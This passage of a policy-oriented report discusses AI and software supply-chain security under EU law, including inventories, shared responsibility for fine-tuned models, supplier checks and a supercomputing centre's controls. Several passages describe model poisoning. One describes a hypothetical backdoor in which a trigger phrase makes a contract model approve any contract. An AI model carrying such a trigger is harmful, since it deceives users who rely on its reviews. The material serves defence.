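The EU's AI Act will add security requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers have moved the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. A high-risk system also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

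### Ingredient lists for software and models

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep a machine-readable one that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Authorities can ask to see it, but manufacturers don't have to publish it.

On 21 October, a firm with complete lists of its software components could have found within minutes every program that contained LiteLLM 1.107.0. A list of only top-level dependencies would have missed programs that included LiteLLM through another package. Even a complete list of LiteLLM's own components would have omitted the scanner that attackers used in March, because it was a tool in the build pipeline, not part of the product.

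Plexal and GCSCC recommend a similar list for AI systems, covering models and datasets, as a defence against poisoned data. The list cannot show that a dataset is poisoned, but a firm can use it to find the affected models once somebody discovers the poisoning. It should include a hash of every file, because a list of model names would not have changed when Mir2k altered the chat templates in its malicious models.

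### Where responsibility runs out

The European Commission explains that the Cyber Resilience Act covers free software only when someone supplies it commercially. A volunteer who publishes a free library and earns nothing from it therefore has no duty under the Act to fix a serious flaw.

An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use may count as an open-source steward. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but it cannot be fined. Stewards will also have to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, though ENISA says this duty does not yet apply. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of its software has a steward's duties for the free one.

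Manufacturers that build the library into their products bear most of the responsibility. They must choose components carefully, fix the flaw in their own product and share the fix with the library's maintainer. Addleshaw Goddard notes that if the library no longer has a maintainer, they need not report the flaw to anyone upstream. One company may then fix its own copy while the flaw remains in everyone else's. A firm that uses the library only in a browser-based chatbot usually has no duty under the Act.

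Exempting volunteers is reasonable, since many would stop publishing if they risked fines. But someone still has to fix their software, so firms that depend on an important library should pay its maintainer or plan to replace the library.

A GPU cloud that rents machines from another cloud creates a different gap. The tenant has a contract with this reseller but usually none with the machines' owner. If each contract allows 72 hours to report an incident, the owner can take three days to tell the reseller, which can take another three to tell the tenant. Stolen credentials could be in use for those six days before the tenant is told, even though both companies met their deadlines.

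A tenant's right to inspect the reseller may be useless if the reseller has no right to inspect the hardware's owner. The tenant should therefore ask for the names of all companies that operate the machines, and for a contract that requires either the owner to warn tenants directly or the reseller to pass on warnings within hours. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a small firm may have to choose a provider that already offers them.

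Responsibility is hardest to trace when several parties have changed the same model. Suppose one company fine-tunes an open-weight model (trains it further on new data) to follow instructions, a second fine-tunes it on legal texts, and a third adapts it for contracts and sells it in an app. Users then discover that a certain phrase makes the model approve any contract.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A company that assembles components into a new product under its own name is responsible for the whole. The seller of an app built from other companies' components would therefore have to deal with a security problem even if one of those companies caused it. It is less clear whether fine-tuning a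 free model counts as modifying a product. CERRE reports that in June 2026 the EU was still writing guidelines on how the AI Act divides responsibility between such companies.

Plexal and GCSCC point out that someone can poison a model during fine-tuning, after it has passed its security checks. Each company that handles the model should therefore test it again and keep copies of the versions it receives and passes on. Once investigators know the phrase that triggers the harmful behaviour, they can try it on each saved version and find the earliest one that responds to it. This takes a few tests, whereas looking for the cause in the final model's weights might never succeed.

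### One team's year

Suppose a firm has a five-person security team for its machine-learning systems, which depend on 12 suppliers, 300 software packages and 20 models. Each person works 1,600 hours a year, so the team has 8,000 hours in total. The times below are assumptions, and the comparison between tasks matters more than the exact totals.

The team makes an inventory in January and repeats it every quarter. A program can list the packages, but people have to find out where each model came from, which staff use it and what it can access. During the spring the team checks the suppliers by reading contracts and audit reports, running tests and following up on unanswered questions.

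The team updates packages every month, normally after a seven-day wait, and replaces its 60 keys every quarter. About twice a month an urgent flaw interrupts this routine, and somebody has to find out whether the firm is affected, block access, test the fix and sometimes replace credentials. Once a quarter, the team also pretends that attackers have compromised a supplier or a package, and measures how long it takes to find every affected machine and replace every exposed key.

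| Task | Assumed work | Hours by hand | Hours with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 320 packages and models, 4 times a year, 15 minutes each | 320 | 52 |
| Supplier checks | 12 suppliers, 40 hours each | 480 | 480 |
| Key replacement | 60 keys, 4 times a year, 30 minutes each | 120 | 12 |
| Package updates | 300 packages, 12 times a year, 10 minutes each | 600 | 180 |
| Model checks | 20 models, 2 new versions each, 5 hours per version | 200 | 200 |
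| Urgent fixes | 24 a year, 12 hours each | 288 | 288 |
| Rehearsals | 4 a year, 60 hours each with preparation | 240 | 240 |
| Total | | 2,248 | 1,452 |

The automated column includes an assumed hour a week to correct the inventory and an hour a month to deal with keys that a program failed to replace. It also includes 180 hours for package updates, assuming that software handles 95% of the 3,600 and that each of the rest takes a person an hour. If building the automation took 200 hours, it would save that much time within about three months.

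Automation changes which kind of growth adds the most work. If the team works by hand, doubling the number of packages adds 900 hours a year and doubling the number of suppliers adds 600. With automation, 300 more packages add about 230 hours, while 12 more suppliers add about 490. Each supplier has its own contract, systems and staff, so the team can reuse little of its work from one supplier to the next.

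The team can use its time better by spending more of it on the suppliers that could cause the most damage. If it spent 80 hours on each of the top four and 10 on each of the others, the total would fall from 480 hours to 400, and the top four would get twice as much time as before.

The work in the table takes 1,452 hours a year, about 18% of the team's time. The rest has to cover alarms, investigations and the firm's own software. If the five take turns being on call, each is on call for more than ten weeks a year. In a firm with only one security specialist, the work in the table would take about 90% of that person's time, so the firm would do better to use fewer suppliers and models.

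Automation also brings a new risk, because a program that can replace all 60 keys needs wide access to the firm's accounts. An attacker who took over this program could do as much damage as one who broke into a LiteLLM gateway, so the team should protect this program before any other.

### Openness and control at a Swiss supercomputing centre

The team also has to work with colleagues who want to try a new model or package the day it comes out. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre faces this conflict on Alps, a 10,752-GPU machine used by researchers in many fields. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes what changed when machine-learning researchers arrived.

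These users wanted to bring their own containers and install new packages quickly, so the centre built tools to let them. The tools also let in software that the centre has not examined. Its staff point to poisoned models and packages as particular risks, and they found attempts to run a program that defeats captchas, the tests websites use to tell people from bots.

The centre allows internet access from Alps but bans web crawling, the automatic collection of large numbers of web pages, because even well-meant crawling could lead websites to block the centre's addresses, which would affect every user. A firewall monitors outgoing traffic, and staff can cut off a particular machine or job. The centre also encourages users to store containers where a scanner can check them, and holds weekly help sessions.

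Hugging Face's dataset workers need to contact only a few known addresses, but a research centre cannot list in advance every site its users will need, so it has to rely more on monitoring. Schuppli and colleagues describe how a centre can balance the two aims, but they do not report how often the monitoring catches anything, so readers cannot judge from their account how well the compromise works.

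Legal risk can weaken security. Hosting a dataset carries more liability than publishing a list of links to its contents, so many researchers share only the links. Over time some of the linked files disappear, and others have been replaced with malware. Publishing a hash with each link would let users reject a changed file, though it would not bring back a missing one.

### Do certificates measure security or paperwork?

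Buyers often check suppliers through questionnaires and certificates, which may show only that a supplier is good at producing documents. In September, LiteLLM could truthfully have said that its releases normally needed approval from a device in its office. It relaxed that rule in the week of the October attack, and a yearly questionnaire would not have recorded the change. The Cyber Resilience Act lets many manufacturers assess their own products and declare them compliant, although products such as hypervisors face stricter checks.

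Documents can't show a customer whether the supplier's machines are up to date today, but they still have some value. A written promise gives the customer grounds to end a contract or claim compensation, and a false declaration can lead to a fine. Preparing for an audit may also make a company notice that nobody is responsible for a task.

Customers can get better evidence by asking providers for facts with dates. For example, a customer can ask a GPU cloud when it finished installing NVIDIA's 30 September driver fixes on all its machines. The provider must then give a date or admit that it doesn't know, whereas almost every provider would say yes if asked, "Do you install security updates promptly?" Customers can also check software versions on the machines they rent, or test whether a hosted model shares its cache between customers.

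Customers need the provider's permission to test isolation, so they should ask for it in the contract. Providers with a bug bounty already permit some testing. If the imagined team spent 10 of its 40 hours per supplier on documents and 30 on tests and dated evidence, it would learn more in the same time. A supplier could still lie about a date, but investigators could check the date against the supplier's records after an incident, which they could not do with a promise to be prompt.
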